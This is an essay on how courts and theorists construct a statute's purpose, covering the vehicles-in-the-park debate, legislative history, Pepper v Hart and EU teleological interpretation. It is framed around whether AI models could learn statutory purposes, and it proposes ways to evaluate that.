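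The insulation law also has a central aim, if the aim is stated generally enough. All 60 supporters wanted people's homes better insulated, although they disagreed about why. Suppose the law pays for panels once a builder has installed them. A firm puts panels up in one house, photographs them, claims the money, and takes them down that afternoon to use in the next house. The firm has followed the wording of the law, but no supporter wanted this result, so a model could recognise the abuse without deciding whether the law was about emissions, bills or jobs.

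Another firm properly insulates a derelict house that will never be lived in. This saves no fuel and lowers nobody's bills, but it employs builders for a week, so 45 of the supporters would feel cheated and 15 might not. A model that had learned only one purpose for the law would judge against the firm or in its favor, depending on which purpose that was.

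## The view that interpreters construct the purpose

A judge has to decide the case of the derelict house even if the 60 supporters of the insulation law never agreed on an aim. Many legal theorists think she should work out a purpose from the words of the law, the problem behind it and the law around it, and that a statute's purpose is the result of doing this well. A company's profit is similarly the result of accountants applying shared rules. Two accountants may reach slightly different figures, but they can still show that a figure is wrong. If purposes are like that, a model could learn to construct them from many examples of people doing so, as it learns other human practices.

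### A military truck in the park

H.L.A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, introduced the example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which Brannon's guide also uses. He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning, so the rule plainly covers a car. He called debatable cases, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars, the "penumbra", and argued that a judge deciding them has to consider what the law ought to be.

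In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1958) replied with the example of a memorial truck, in perfect working order, that some local patriots want to mount on a pedestal. A truck is clearly a vehicle, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered this one without asking what the rule was for. He thought an ordinary car was an easy case only because a noisy car has to stay out whether the rule protects quiet or the safety of people strolling. On his account, judges rely on purpose even in easy cases, without noticing.

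In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) points out that the truck is not an ideal example, because a truck fixed to a pedestal is arguably no longer a vehicle. He prefers another of Fuller's cases, a law against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest a passenger who nodded off sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., and a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is not yet asleep. Only the passenger was asleep, but the law is obviously aimed at people like the man with the blanket.

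Schauer also thinks Fuller went too far in denying that words have a meaning of their own. The truck is puzzling only because we already know that trucks are vehicles. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. This seems right, but Fuller had a better example for his claim about meaning. A reader who sees only "All improvements must be promptly reported to" can hardly tell what "improvements" are. They are changes in patients' health if the sentence ends with "the head nurse", and building works if it ends with "the Town Planning Authority". The reader chooses between these meanings by asking what such a rule could be for.

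Fuller wrote that interpreters try to discern the thought behind a statute but inevitably help to create it, as they try to make the statute "a coherent, workable whole". In 1983 H.L.A. Hart moved some way towards Fuller, accepting that a legal system could identify a rule's clear cases by its purpose instead of its words, and a court in such a system might well let the truck stay. On Schauer's reading, they still disagreed about whether every legal system has to work this way, as Fuller believed, or only some do.

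### Rules for constructing a purpose

Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, whose advice to presume a reasonable legislature appears above, set out their method in *The Legal Process*, teaching materials that Harvard circulated from 1958. Kennedy's *Utopian Rationalism in American Legal Thought* (2022) describes the materials as an answer to the awkward question of why unelected judges in a democracy should have power to make law. Smith's *What is Statutory Purpose?* (2019) explains that Hart and Sacks told courts to compare the law before and after a statute, ask why reasonable legislators would have made that change, and consider how the statute fits into the legal system as a whole.

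A judge could apply this method to the insulation law. Households paid for their own insulation before the law passed, and afterwards the public paid for owner-occupiers' insulation. A reasonable legislator might make that change so that people who would otherwise put off the expense could have warmer homes. The derelict house then falls outside the purpose, because nobody will live in it. The judge can reach this answer without counting how many supporters wanted jobs for builders.

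Smith doubts that this settles as much as it appears to. Reasonable people disagree about politics, so a judge still has to choose which reasonable legislator to imagine. Some statutes are also so bad that no reasonable legislator would have passed them, and it is odd to conclude that they had no purpose. A judge who presumed reasonable aims might decide, for example, that the literacy tests existed to secure an informed electorate. A model that learned Hart and Sacks's presumption without their exception for unmistakable cases would routinely describe bad laws as well-meant.

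Aharon Barak, in *Purposive Interpretation in Law*, gives the actual author more weight. Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, asks the interpreter to establish the range of meanings that the words can bear, and then to use the purpose to choose among them. He combines two kinds of purpose:

- The subjective purpose is what the text's author actually intended.
- The objective purpose is what a reasonable author, and the legal system at the time of interpretation, would intend by the text. According to Smith, it includes the system's fundamental values, so it is broader than the aim of Hart and Sacks's reasonable legislator.

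When the subjective and objective purposes differ, the weight of each depends on the kind of text. In a will, the subjective purpose counts for a lot. If a man leaves "my fleet" to his niece, and his family knows that he always called his two bicycles the fleet, she gets the bicycles. In a constitution the objective purpose counts for more, and statutes fall in between. Barak thinks a text has no "true" meaning that exists before interpretation, only a "proper" one. But, like most purposivists, he treats the language as a limit on what a text can be interpreted to mean.

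Ronald Dworkin's judge looks for the best justification of the law, not for what a legislator would have wanted. As Caputo describes it, the judge thinks of several principles that could decide the case and discards those that don't fit the precedents and the wider legal system. She then chooses the remaining principle that shows the law in its best moral light, using her own sense of justice and her community's views of fairness. If the two conflict, she has to decide between them herself.

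*Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case, is a well-known test of such theories. Elmer Palmer had murdered his grandfather, whose will named him as an heir. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court refused Palmer the inheritance. One possible principle is that courts carry out valid wills whatever the heirs have done, and another is that nobody should profit from his own crime. On Dworkin's theory, a judge who finds some support for both in earlier decisions would prefer the one that makes the law more just.

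### How broadly to state the aim

Each of these methods leaves the interpreter to decide how broadly to state the purpose, which lawyers call its level of generality. Most aims are also steps towards broader aims. Smith borrows an example from the legal scholar Jeffrey Goldsworthy. The drafters of a constitution may fix judges' salaries to keep judges independent. Independence helps to make judges' decisions impartial, which promotes justice, which promotes human dignity. Any of these could be "the purpose" of the salary clause. Radin noticed this in 1930 and concluded that judges simply have a choice.

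The interpreter's choice of purpose affects the result. A town might ban motor traffic from its park to protect pedestrians from injury, and want to protect them so that visitors can enjoy themselves. The noisy toy car in the table is a child's pedal car with a loud siren.

| The aim of the park rule | Bicycle | Ambulance on a call | Noisy toy car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep motor traffic out of the park | Allow | Keep out | Allow |
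| Protect people on foot from collisions | Keep out | Keep out | Allow |
| Let visitors enjoy the park in peace and safety | Depends on the cyclists | Allow | Keep out |

Each of these aims gives a different set of results. The broadest is also the least definite, because cyclists are visitors too and somebody has to balance their enjoyment against other people's. Aims can also differ when they are equally broad. If the town banned motor traffic for quiet rather than to prevent collisions, the bicycle could come in but the toy car would have to stay out.

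Fuller saw that a very broad statement of a law's purpose can reverse the law. In his example, a statute bans the sale of absinthe in order to promote health. A judge who believes absinthe is healthy could read the statute as an instruction to sell it. Fuller answered that judges may be creative only within a statute's structure, which comes partly from its own provisions and partly from its relation to other rules. He admitted that this was less precise than he would have liked. Smith suggests including the legislators' chosen means in the statement of the purpose. If the absinthe law aims to promote health by keeping absinthe off the market, nobody can use it to justify selling absinthe.

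An interpreter can also limit the purpose by asking what problem existed before the legislature acted. Lawyers call this the mischief rule, and Bray (2021), in *The Mischief Rule*, defends it as a guide to where an interpreter should stop when words could be read broadly or narrowly. If the town passed its park rule because delivery vans were using the park as a short cut, a judge has a reason to let the bicycle in, but if a cyclist had knocked down a child, she has a reason to keep it out. Bray adds that the rule helps against clever evasions. For example, a delivery firm that swaps its vans for large cargo tricycles and calls them bicycles has recreated the problem. But people can also describe a problem broadly or narrowly. One councillor may have objected to vans and another to any commercial traffic, so the mischief rule narrows the choice of purpose without settling it.

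Theorists also disagree about how broad an aim judges should use. Dworkin's judge may appeal to principles as general as justice and fairness. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose view Caputo contrasts with Dworkin's, thinks legal reasoning works by analogy with decided cases and uses only principles of low generality.

AI developers face a similar choice when they write instructions. Caputo reports an experiment in which researchers gave a model a single principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. The model was better at detecting harmful answers than one trained on people's ratings, but more specific principles gave the researchers more control over particular kinds of behaviour. The researchers warned that a model will interpret "good for humanity" using whatever its training data suggests, and that this can be hard to detect until the model is in use. A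 model given only a broad purpose for a statute will also fill in the rest from its training data.

### Agreement with interpreters as the training target

Radin's doubts suggested that a model trained to state purposes would learn only to agree with the people who wrote its answers. Someone who thinks interpreters construct purposes can accept this, because on this view knowing a purpose mostly means agreeing with competent interpreters about new cases. Two lawyers may describe the same rule's purpose at different levels of generality, but developers can avoid this problem by asking them to decide cases about bicycles, ambulances and toy cars, and then testing the model on cases it has not seen.

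The test cases need to be ones where the purpose affects the answer. Every model will keep an ordinary noisy car out of the park, but on Fuller's argument this reveals little, because the car has to stay out on any plausible view of the rule's aim. Developers also need to know how often competent people agree. If two panels of experienced lawyers agree on 85 of 100 new cases, a model that agrees with either panel on about 85 is doing roughly as well as another panel would.

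The answers depend on which interpreters the developers choose. Schauer uses baseball to explain how meaning can depend on a community without being up to each individual. Umpires in America's two major leagues once used different strike zones under the same rulebook. An American League umpire who used the National League's strike zone would have been making a mistake. Lawyers are a community too, and they give words such as "trespass" and "complaint" meanings that other people do not. A model trained mostly on ordinary writing could correctly predict how the public understands a statute but be wrong about how a court will apply it.

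Barak's objective purpose depends on the legal system at the time of interpretation, so it can change while the text stays the same. Facts change too. In 1958 Fuller could assume that a car was both noisy and dangerous, but an electric car at walking pace is nearly silent, so a judge now has to decide whether the rule protects quiet or safety, a choice a judge in 1958 did not face. A model trained on a century of opinions as if they were all equally current might learn an average of different periods' practice that no court has followed. Developers should attach a place and a date to each answer and ask the model, for example, how an Ohio court would read the park rule in 2026.

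Caputo describes a method that researchers at the University of Washington developed for collecting suitable examples. They took legal questions from an online advice forum and asked legal experts to judge several possible AI answers. The experts explained which facts would have changed their preference, such as many of a game's players being children. A language model then wrote new versions of each question with those facts altered, for members of the public to assess. When Caputo wrote, the researchers had not yet trained a model on these cases. For the park rule, the altered facts could include speed, noise and whether anyone was hurt. A model that changed its answer when the experts did would show some grasp of the purpose, although it might still mishandle a fact that no expert had mentioned.

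### Whether a model would learn judges' policy preferences

If judges help to create purposes, critics have more reason to worry that judges will reach the results they prefer. Duncan Kennedy made a related charge against Hart and Sacks in a paper he wrote in 1970 but published only half a century later. He argued that their scheme was indeterminate, so people could use it strategically while appearing to be constrained by rational law. A model trained to agree with such judges would learn both their politics and how to present them as neutral interpretation. That could be worse than an openly political model, since its users would have less reason to be suspicious.

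Defenders reply that the shared method rules out many interpretations. A judge who dislikes cyclists might keep bicycles out of the park, but she cannot use the same rule to ban poppies, because the words don't allow it. Dworkin's judge has to discard a principle that conflicts with most of the important precedents, however much she likes it. Judges also have to publish their reasons, which higher courts and other lawyers can criticize.

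*Riggs* suggests that the defenders are partly right. Schauer notes that the majority and the dissent agreed that the statute's words, read literally, gave Palmer the property. They disagreed about whether the words should decide the case. The judges' shared training had narrowed the dispute to that question but could not settle it. Dworkin's own theory leaves such a question partly to the judge's sense of justice, so his followers can hardly deny that the judge's values matter there.

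Schauer describes a stricter alternative, formalism, in which judges apply the words and accept some bad results rather than give officials the power to improve on them. This leaves less room for judges' preferences, but a model would also learn less about purpose from the court opinions.

Developers could measure how much of the practice of interpretation judges share. They could train one model on opinions by judges whom Democratic presidents appointed and another on opinions by Republican appointees, then test each on the other group's cases. If judges rely mostly on a shared method, each model should do nearly as well on the other group's cases as on its own group's. If accuracy falls sharply in labour cases but not in tax cases, the developers will know that judges' preferences matter more in labour cases.

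Even this test would probably exaggerate the role of politics, because it uses only litigated cases. Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar whom Schauer quotes, thought litigated cases were as untypical of ordinary disputes as "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" is of normal life. A park keeper who turns away vans all summer is also applying the rule, and judges of either party would agree with him. Developers could give more weight to cases on which judges with different politics agreed. The model would then learn fewer of any one group's preferences, but it would also learn less from hard cases such as *Riggs*.

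## Whether legislative records show what a statute was for

A model could learn what laws are for from court opinions and also from legislative history, the records that legislatures keep of how they made each law. The people who wrote those records often explained what they wanted the law to do, but some were also trying to influence the judges who would read them. According to *Leviathan and Interpretive Revolution*, legislative history appeared in more than half of the US Supreme Court's opinions on federal statutes in the 1980s and caused no controversy. American judges have argued about it since then.

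### Who writes the record, and why

A bill in Congress usually goes first to a committee. The committee hears witnesses, then debates and amends the bill at a meeting called a markup. It sends the bill to the full House or Senate with a report. The committee's staff write the report, partly for other members who need to know what the bill does and partly for the agencies and courts that will apply it. If the two chambers pass different versions, negotiators from both agree on one text and explain it in a conference report.

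Members also make speeches in the chamber. A bill's sponsor knows it better than most people but wants it to pass, and may describe it differently to different colleagues. Opponents have a reason to exaggerate what the bill will do.

Drafts and rejected amendments record choices of wording but usually not the reasons for them. If the insulation bill had covered "all homes" in its first draft and only owner-occupied homes in its last, a reader could be fairly sure somebody had narrowed it on purpose. A rejected amendment is harder to interpret. Members might vote against adding canal boats because they don't want to pay to insulate boats, or because they think "homes" already includes them.

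Presidents sometimes issue a signing statement when they sign a bill. Lawyers in the administration write it after Congress has finished, so it is better evidence of how the government will apply the law than of what legislators wanted.

For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) interviewed 137 congressional staff about which parts of the legislative record they trust. The staff were responsible for drafting legislation, and most were lawyers. They were split about equally between the House and the Senate and between the two parties, and came from 26 committees and the professional drafting offices. The interviews took place over five months in 2011 and 2012. Everyone answered the same 171 questions and could add comments. The table gives their ratings of seven kinds of legislative history.

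| Source | Who produces it | Very reliable | Somewhat reliable | Not reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference report | Negotiators from both chambers and their staff | 71% | 22% | 4% |
| Committee report supporting the bill | Committee staff, for the majority | 69% | 28% | 2% |
| Committee report opposing the bill | Staff of the members who disagree | 29% | 48% | 19% |
| Hearing transcript | Witnesses and the members questioning them | 20% | 50% | 27% |
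| Speech supporting the bill | Individual members | 14% | 61% | 24% |
| Speech by a party leader | Leaders, often to rally votes | 12% | 53% | 34% |
| Speech opposing the bill | Individual members | 7% | 45% | 47% |

Gluck and Bressman had the impression that the staff trusted documents that recorded an agreement among several people. That would also explain why some praised colloquies, which are scripted conversations in the chamber between a committee's chair and its senior member from the other party. Courts have generally given colloquies little weight. About a tenth of the staff said that speeches by the sponsor or the committee's leaders deserved more trust than other speeches.

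Most of the staff who gave these ratings worked for committees, and 80% wrote legislative history themselves, so they were partly rating their own work. This could explain why they rated committee reports so far above party leaders' speeches. It is less likely to explain why they trusted hearings less than conference reports, since committees produce the hearings too.

The ranking also changes with the kind of law. A committee report describes the bill as the committee left it, so if members rewrite the bill afterwards, the later speeches may be better evidence. Over half the staff said that legislative history plays a different role in omnibus bills, which combine many proposals, because there is less of it and it is often confused. In laws that allocate money, the report can matter more than the text. One staff member said of such a law, "The bill is just a bunch of numbers", and the report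 describes the projects the money is for. But the Supreme Court has tended to give these reports particularly little weight.

### Scalia's young staffer

In *Blanchard v. Bergeron* (1989), a man had won damages from a sheriff's deputy who beat him, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether his agreement with his lawyer limited the fee the deputy should pay. The majority relied partly on earlier cases that a committee had cited in its report on the fees statute. Justice Antonin Scalia, the Court's best-known textualist, agreed with the result but objected to using the report this way. He thought that a staff member had added the citations to influence courts, perhaps at a lobbyist's suggestion, and that few members of Congress would have read them. Gluck and Bressman quote his remark, "What a heady feeling it must be for a young staffer", about the power this gives an unelected assistant.

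The staff rejected this account of their role. More than 100 of the 137 thought it made no difference whether a member or an assistant had written a piece of legislative history. They said that members approve what their staff write, and that an assistant who ignored a member's wishes would be fired. Several added that members don't read the text of bills either and rely on summaries. If so, the complaint that few members read committee reports applies to the statute as well, although members do vote on the statute.

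An assistant who is loyal to her own member can still mislead a court about what the majority wanted. More than 90% of the staff surveyed said that drafters use legislative history to influence how judges interpret a law, and 92% said that it helps to secure a political deal. One described colloquies meant to win over an undecided member, saying "People will say anything at that point". In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), a case about a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, the government's side relied on a colloquy between Senators Kyl and Graham about a recent statute. The Supreme Court noted that the senators appeared to have inserted it into the record after the debate. Some of the staff surveyed named the Kyl–Graham colloquy as one that nobody should trust.

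Critics also accuse judges of selective citation, as Easterbrook did when he complained that they hear what they want to hear in the debates. *Liberal Justices' Reliance on Legislative History* (2008) describes a related criticism, that dictionaries and canons are neutral but partisans write the reports and speeches. A more thorough reader could correct selective citation, but planted statements are a fault in the record itself.

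Scalia objected still more strongly to statements that legislators make after a law has passed. In *Sullivan v. Finkelstein* he called "subsequent legislative history" a contradiction in terms, since nobody could have relied on it when voting. Some staff saw this differently, saying that the people who know a bill best are often too busy finishing it to write the explanation until just afterwards, though one added that "a really long delay is fishy". It is reasonable to use these later explanations to find out what the drafters meant, but Scalia's objection is reasonable if the question is what the members agreed to.

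### Katzmann's defence

Robert Katzmann, a federal appeals judge, defended the use of legislative history in a lecture published in 2012 and in his book *Judging Statutes* (2014). He argued that judges who want to respect Congress should pay attention to the documents its members use to explain their work to one another. Senators outside the committee learn what a bill does mainly from the committee's report, and the agency that will apply the law studies the report too. On this view, a judge who ignores the report knows less about the law than the legislators who passed it.

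Congressional staff said in the survey that they consult old reports when they amend a law, and that when a bill arrives from the House, Senate staff look first at its legislative history there. Fifteen percent volunteered that some details do not belong in a statute even when everyone agrees on them. One said that the report is the place for "little examples of this is what we mean". Such examples would help a model learn a statute's purpose because they show how the drafters expected the general words to apply.

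In the second part of their study, published in 2014, Bressman and Gluck found that the structure and procedures of Congress shape the details of statutes more than courts' rules do. Specialist drafting offices write most of the text, while committee staff settle the policy. The people who write a committee report may therefore be closer to the aim of a law than the people who chose its words.

The staff thought less of the rules that judges use in place of legislative history. Courts often assume, for example, that each word in a statute must add something. The staff knew this rule but said that they repeat themselves anyway, to satisfy the different groups whose support they need. A model that learned only from judicial opinions might find a separate purpose behind each of two words that the drafters had added to please two lobbies. The staff also did not consult dictionaries when drafting,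 and most had never heard of the rules that require Congress to use especially clear words to achieve certain results. They did know *Chevron*, the doctrine that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, but Congress had been writing laws with it in mind for 40 years.

Manning does not think the survey overturns the sceptics' starting point, that a legislature has no single intention. The survey collects the impressions of individual staff, he argues, and hundreds of members still voted for the law for their own reasons. This is a good objection to treating the survey as proof of a single intention, but a report can still be evidence of what the bill's authors were trying to do.

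In *Arlington*, strong evidence of what the negotiators in Congress intended did not decide the case. Katzmann wrote the appeals court's opinion awarding the parents their expert's fees. The conference report, the kind of document that congressional staff trust most, had stated that the negotiators intended the words about attorneys' fees to include the expenses of expert witnesses. The Supreme Court reversed, partly because the statute attached conditions to federal money and the states were entitled to clear notice of those conditions. A model that relied on the conference report would have correctly identified what the negotiators wanted but predicted the wrong winner.

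Katzmann also wanted Congress to make its legislative history more reliable. If Congress marked the documents it meant courts to use, judges would no longer have to guess whether a speech was meant for them or for voters.

### Purposes that legislators enact

Scalia's objection does not apply to statements of purpose in the statute itself, because members voted on those words and an outsider cannot add them after the debate. A statute may open with a purpose clause, which states its aims, or with findings, in which the legislature describes the problem.

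Purpose clauses are usually too general to decide a difficult case. The aim of educating disabled children, for example, did not settle who should pay for the expert in *Arlington*. Purpose clauses are also easy to agree on. The 60 supporters of the insulation law could have listed lower emissions, lower bills and new jobs without giving up anything, but that list would not have settled the case of the derelict house. Findings can be more useful. A finding that elderly owners cannot afford to insulate their homes, for example, identifies a problem that does not arise with a derelict house.

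The European Union's treaties require lawmakers to give reasons for their laws, which they do in numbered paragraphs called recitals, placed before the binding articles. Recitals are often detailed, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that they have no binding force of their own and cannot justify departing from the articles. Negotiators can therefore use a recital to record something that they could not get into an article. For example, a recital in the EU's data protection regulation lists a right to an explanation among the safeguards for people subject to decisions made entirely by computer. The corresponding article omits it, and lawyers argued for years about whether the right existed. A model should treat a recital as strong evidence of what lawmakers discussed but weaker evidence that they all accepted it.

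### Ministers' statements in British courts

For about two centuries, British courts refused to use the record of parliamentary debates to interpret statutes. The House of Lords, then the highest court, changed this in *Pepper (Inspector of Taxes) v Hart* (1992). Teachers at a private school paid a fifth of the normal fees for their own sons, and they owed tax on the "cost" of this benefit. The tax authority said this meant an equal share of the cost of running the school. The teachers said it meant only the small extra cost of a few more boys. When the bill was in Parliament, a Treasury minister had interpreted it the same way as the teachers, and the judges let them rely on the minister's statement.

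Lord Browne-Wilkinson, who gave the leading speech, set three conditions, which CASCAIDr's *Pepper v Hart* (2017) summarises:

- The legislation is ambiguous or obscure, or its literal meaning leads to an absurdity.
- The material consists of statements by a minister or another promoter of the bill, with any other parliamentary material needed to understand them.
- The statements are clear.

The second condition excludes most speeches, including those of opponents. It suits a system in which the government writes most bills and a minister explains them, whereas in Congress committees do much of this work. But it creates a problem, because a minister speaks for the government, and Parliament passes laws partly to limit governments.

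Later judges narrowed the *Pepper* rule, partly for this reason. In *Spath Holme* (2000), the Lords insisted on its conditions and were reluctant to apply it to disputes about the scope of a minister's power rather than the meaning of a particular phrase. In 2003 Lord Nicholls warned that a minister's view of a bill is not the same as Parliament's. Fetherstonhaugh reports in *Is the Pepper rule spicing up litigation?* that Lord Neuberger, a former president of the UK Supreme Court, chose *Pepper* when an interviewer asked which decision he would overrule.

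In *R (on the application of O)* (2022), the Supreme Court restated how courts should rank a statute's words against the records behind it. A child who was born in Britain and had always lived there had a right to register as a citizen at ten, but her mother could not afford the £973 fee, of which only £386 was the cost of processing the application. The child's lawyers argued that Parliament could not have meant to allow a fee that made the right useless to many children. Lord Hodge wrote that the enacted words are the primary source of a statute's meaning, because citizens should be able to rely on what they read. Explanatory notes, official reports and government policy papers are secondary. They can show a law's purpose, the problem behind it and even an ambiguity in its words, but they cannot displace clear words that produce no absurdity. The child lost because Parliament had expressly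 allowed fees above cost to help pay for the rest of the immigration system.

Lord Hodge's secondary sources are attractive as training material. An official report that recommends a law usually comes out before the bill and is not written to win votes. It may therefore describe the problem more candidly than speeches in Parliament do, although Parliament may enact only part of what the report recommends.

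### What a model gains from the record and what it inherits

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model can find the purpose of an American or British statute from its committee reports and debates. The closest experiment is in Lucau and Voicu (2026), *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, which used 15 Romanian law proposals. They gave six models a description of each proposed change, without the official memorandum explaining it, and asked them to write the most likely memorandum. Each model did this five times for each proposal, and another model scored the 450 answers from 1 to 5 for closeness to the real memorandum.

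The three best models averaged about 4.6, and three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. Proposals that implemented EU directives or amended procedures were the easiest, averaging 4.53. A proposal to set aside money for a particular religious institution averaged only 3.93. In such cases the models gave plausible general reasons instead of the actual political ones.

The differences are probably larger than they look, because the scoring model never gave less than 3. It also tended to give longer answers higher marks, and the best models wrote much longer answers. The memoranda came from public websites, so some may have been in the models' training data. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can predict the official reason, which may leave out some supporters' aims.

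Other recent projects test neighbouring skills:

- *The Massive Legal Embedding Benchmark (MLEB)* (2025) tests whether search software can match 500 Irish and 78 British laws to their long titles, the opening statements of what each law covers and is for. Software could often succeed by recognising the subject.
- *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) links 233 transcripts of Greek parliamentary sittings to the laws that followed, but legal experts have yet to check the results.
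- The Congressional Research Service spent two years testing six models on 3,000 summaries of bills, as the news site Legis1 reported. Its director told a House committee in June 2026 that AI could not yet replace human experts in analysing legislation.

A model's clearest advantage is that it can read all of a statute's legislative history. In *Holy Trinity*, the Supreme Court relied on a Senate committee's report. The committee would have preferred the words "manual labor", but left the bill unchanged because it expected courts to read it that way and did not want to delay it. The bill did not pass in that session, and the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argued in 1998 that the Court had missed the Senate's later debate, which suggested a broader meaning. Carol Chomsky, another legal scholar, read the same history in the Court's favour. A model that had processed the whole record could at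 least have shown the judges both the report and the later debate.

Members of Congress talk far more than they write reports, so a model trained on the raw record could also be misled by the large amount of material that staff trust least. Developers could label each document with its author, its date and the version of the bill it describes, and give more weight to reports and to joint statements by leaders of both parties. They could not easily supply what staff know about one another, such as which members have a reputation for inserting misleading comments. Seventeen of the 137 staff said that their trust in legislative history depends on who wrote it. Records of markups, which many staff thought especially revealing, are often hard to obtain.

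Labels taken from court opinions can blur the difference between what legislators said they wanted and what a judge presumed they wanted. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025), a study of Czech courts, puts arguments from parliamentary records in the same category as arguments that assume a rational lawmaker, so a model trained on that category would not learn to tell them apart. *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026), a German benchmark, has a narrower category for arguments about the aims of the legislature that made the law.

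Models may also make it more worthwhile to plant statements in the legislative record. A lobbyist who gets one helpful sentence into 5,000 pages of debate now has to hope that a lawyer finds it, but a model that reads every page will find it. Developers could measure this risk by adding an invented colloquy to a real record and comparing the purpose the model gives for the statute before and after. A careful reader would notice that only two members took part in the colloquy and that no opponent had a chance to reply.

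## How far courts in different legal systems rely on purpose

A model that has learned a statute's purpose must also know how much weight the court hearing the case gives to purpose. In *Sturgeon v Condor* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice gave compensation to delayed airline passengers under a regulation whose text provided it for cancelled flights but not for delays. Judges who reasoned as Justice Alito did in *Arlington* would almost certainly have refused, and both courts would have used purpose correctly by their own standards.

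### Wording, context and objectives in the EU court

The Court of Justice interprets EU law for the national courts of the EU's 27 member states. It considers a provision's wording, its context, and the objectives of the rules to which it belongs, and it looks at the objectives even when the wording is not ambiguous. European lawyers call reading a rule by its aim teleological interpretation. *To Say What the Law of the EU Is* (Lenaerts and Gutiérrez-Fons, 2013) is a guide to the Court's methods, and Lenaerts has since become the Court's president.

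Max-EuP 2012's *Interpretation of EU Law*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that the Court of Justice rarely relies on a law's history to establish what the negotiators wanted, partly because the record is often complex and incompletely published. The Court takes a law's objectives mostly from the legal texts themselves, including the recitals.

EU laws exist in 24 languages, all equally authoritative, and the versions sometimes differ. *Stauder v City of Ulm* (1969) concerned a scheme to sell off surplus butter by letting people on welfare buy it cheaply. The German version required them to present a coupon with their name on it, while the French version required only a coupon that officials could match to an individual. Erich Stauder objected to revealing his name to a shopkeeper. The Court of Justice compared the versions, considered the scheme's purpose, and chose the reading that did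 not require names, since the butter could reach the right people without them.

*Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita* (1982) made this practice a requirement for national judges. A country's highest courts must send questions of EU law to the Court of Justice unless the answer is obvious. Under *CILFIT*, judges who want to decide such a question themselves must be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to the courts of the other member states, and must remember that interpretation involves comparing the language versions. Few judges can read more than three or four of them, and in 2021 the Court accepted that judges need not check every version.

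Practice falls well short of even the relaxed rule. Van der Jeught (2025), in *Multilingualism Paradox*, cites his own small study of the Netherlands, which found that judges had no systematic way to spot differences between language versions. A language model could spot them cheaply, although it will probably be less reliable in Maltese than in French. A court would still have to resolve the differences. Szabados, in *The Role of Language in Legal Interpretation*, notes that the Court gives no language priority and often turns to purpose and context instead, and he doubts that this makes the law more predictable.

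The Court also argues from effectiveness, which lawyers often call *effet utile*. If a provision has several possible readings, the Court prefers the one that gives it practical effect. In *Francovich* (1991), it went further and recognized a duty that the treaties did not state. Italy had failed to set up a fund, required by an EU directive, to pay workers whose employers went bankrupt. The Court held that a state must compensate people harmed by such a failure, because EU law would otherwise lose much of its effect.

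*Sturgeon* is closer to the cases in which a rule's wording and purpose point to different results. The Sturgeon family got home from Toronto about 25 hours late. The regulation entitled passengers to between €250 and €600 for a cancelled flight, but only to help such as meals, a hotel and, after five hours, a refund for a delayed one. An airline could therefore avoid paying compensation by calling a very late flight "delayed". The Court reasoned that the regulation aimed to protect passengers against lost time, and that it would be unequal to treat passengers on delayed and cancelled flights differently when they lost as much time. It gave compensation to passengers who arrived three or more hours late.

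### Whether teleological judges make law

Critics think that judges who reason like this are legislating. The Court of Justice holds that purpose cannot override clear and precise words, but the airline regulation was fairly clear about which passengers were owed money and which were owed only food. *Four Recent Takes on the Legal Reasoning of the ECJ* (2015), a review of four books on the Court, opens with the common complaint that it interprets too creatively and pays too much attention to purpose. The effectiveness argument is especially open to this complaint because almost any extension of a law makes the law more effective at something, so the argument rarely limits how far a judge can extend it.

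Defenders of the Court point to how EU law is made. Governments with different languages and legal traditions negotiate it, often in broad terms, and treaty changes need every state's consent, so gaps stay open unless the Court fills them. Suvi Sankari, in *Constitutional Pluralism and Judicial Adjudication*, describes the Court's usual approach as minimalist, leaving room for national courts. Davor Petrić thinks "a teleological court" is a misleading label and prefers "a contextualist court". Famous cases such as *Francovich* make the Court look bolder than it is in an ordinary dispute about customs codes.

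Defenders also point out that legislators can in principle reverse an interpretation they dislike. But the European Commission proposed longer delay thresholds in 2013, and governments argued about them for more than a decade while the three-hour rule remained law. The strongest point against the Court seems to me to be that its interpretation was hard to justify from the text and then became difficult to remove.

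National courts sometimes resist the EU Court of Justice's rulings. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a ruling that had upheld the European Central Bank's bond purchases, and called its reasoning incomprehensible. Doroga and Mercescu (2021) examine the German decision as a challenge to the EU court's methods as well as to its result.

### The German canons and the dispute about whose aim counts

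German law students learn four ways of interpreting a statute: by its wording, its place in the legal system, its history and its purpose. They usually credit the list to Friedrich Carl von Savigny, but the four elements he set out in 1840 were grammatical, logical, historical and systematic. He was wary of arguments from purpose, which later lawyers gave equal standing with the other methods. Karl Larenz, whose textbook on legal method first appeared in 1960, distinguished the aims of the legislature that passed the statute from what he called objective-teleological criteria, such as the nature of the matter being regulated and the principles behind the law.

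German lawyers have argued over whether a subjective or an objective theory should govern how statutes are interpreted. The subjective theory puts the enacting legislature's aims first, and the objective theory lets a statute's purpose develop as conditions change. The two resemble Barak's subjective and objective purposes, but Barak weighs his against each other. Germany's Constitutional Court leaned towards the objective theory in 1952, when it said that interpretation should follow the legislature's "objectivised" will as it appears from the words and their context.

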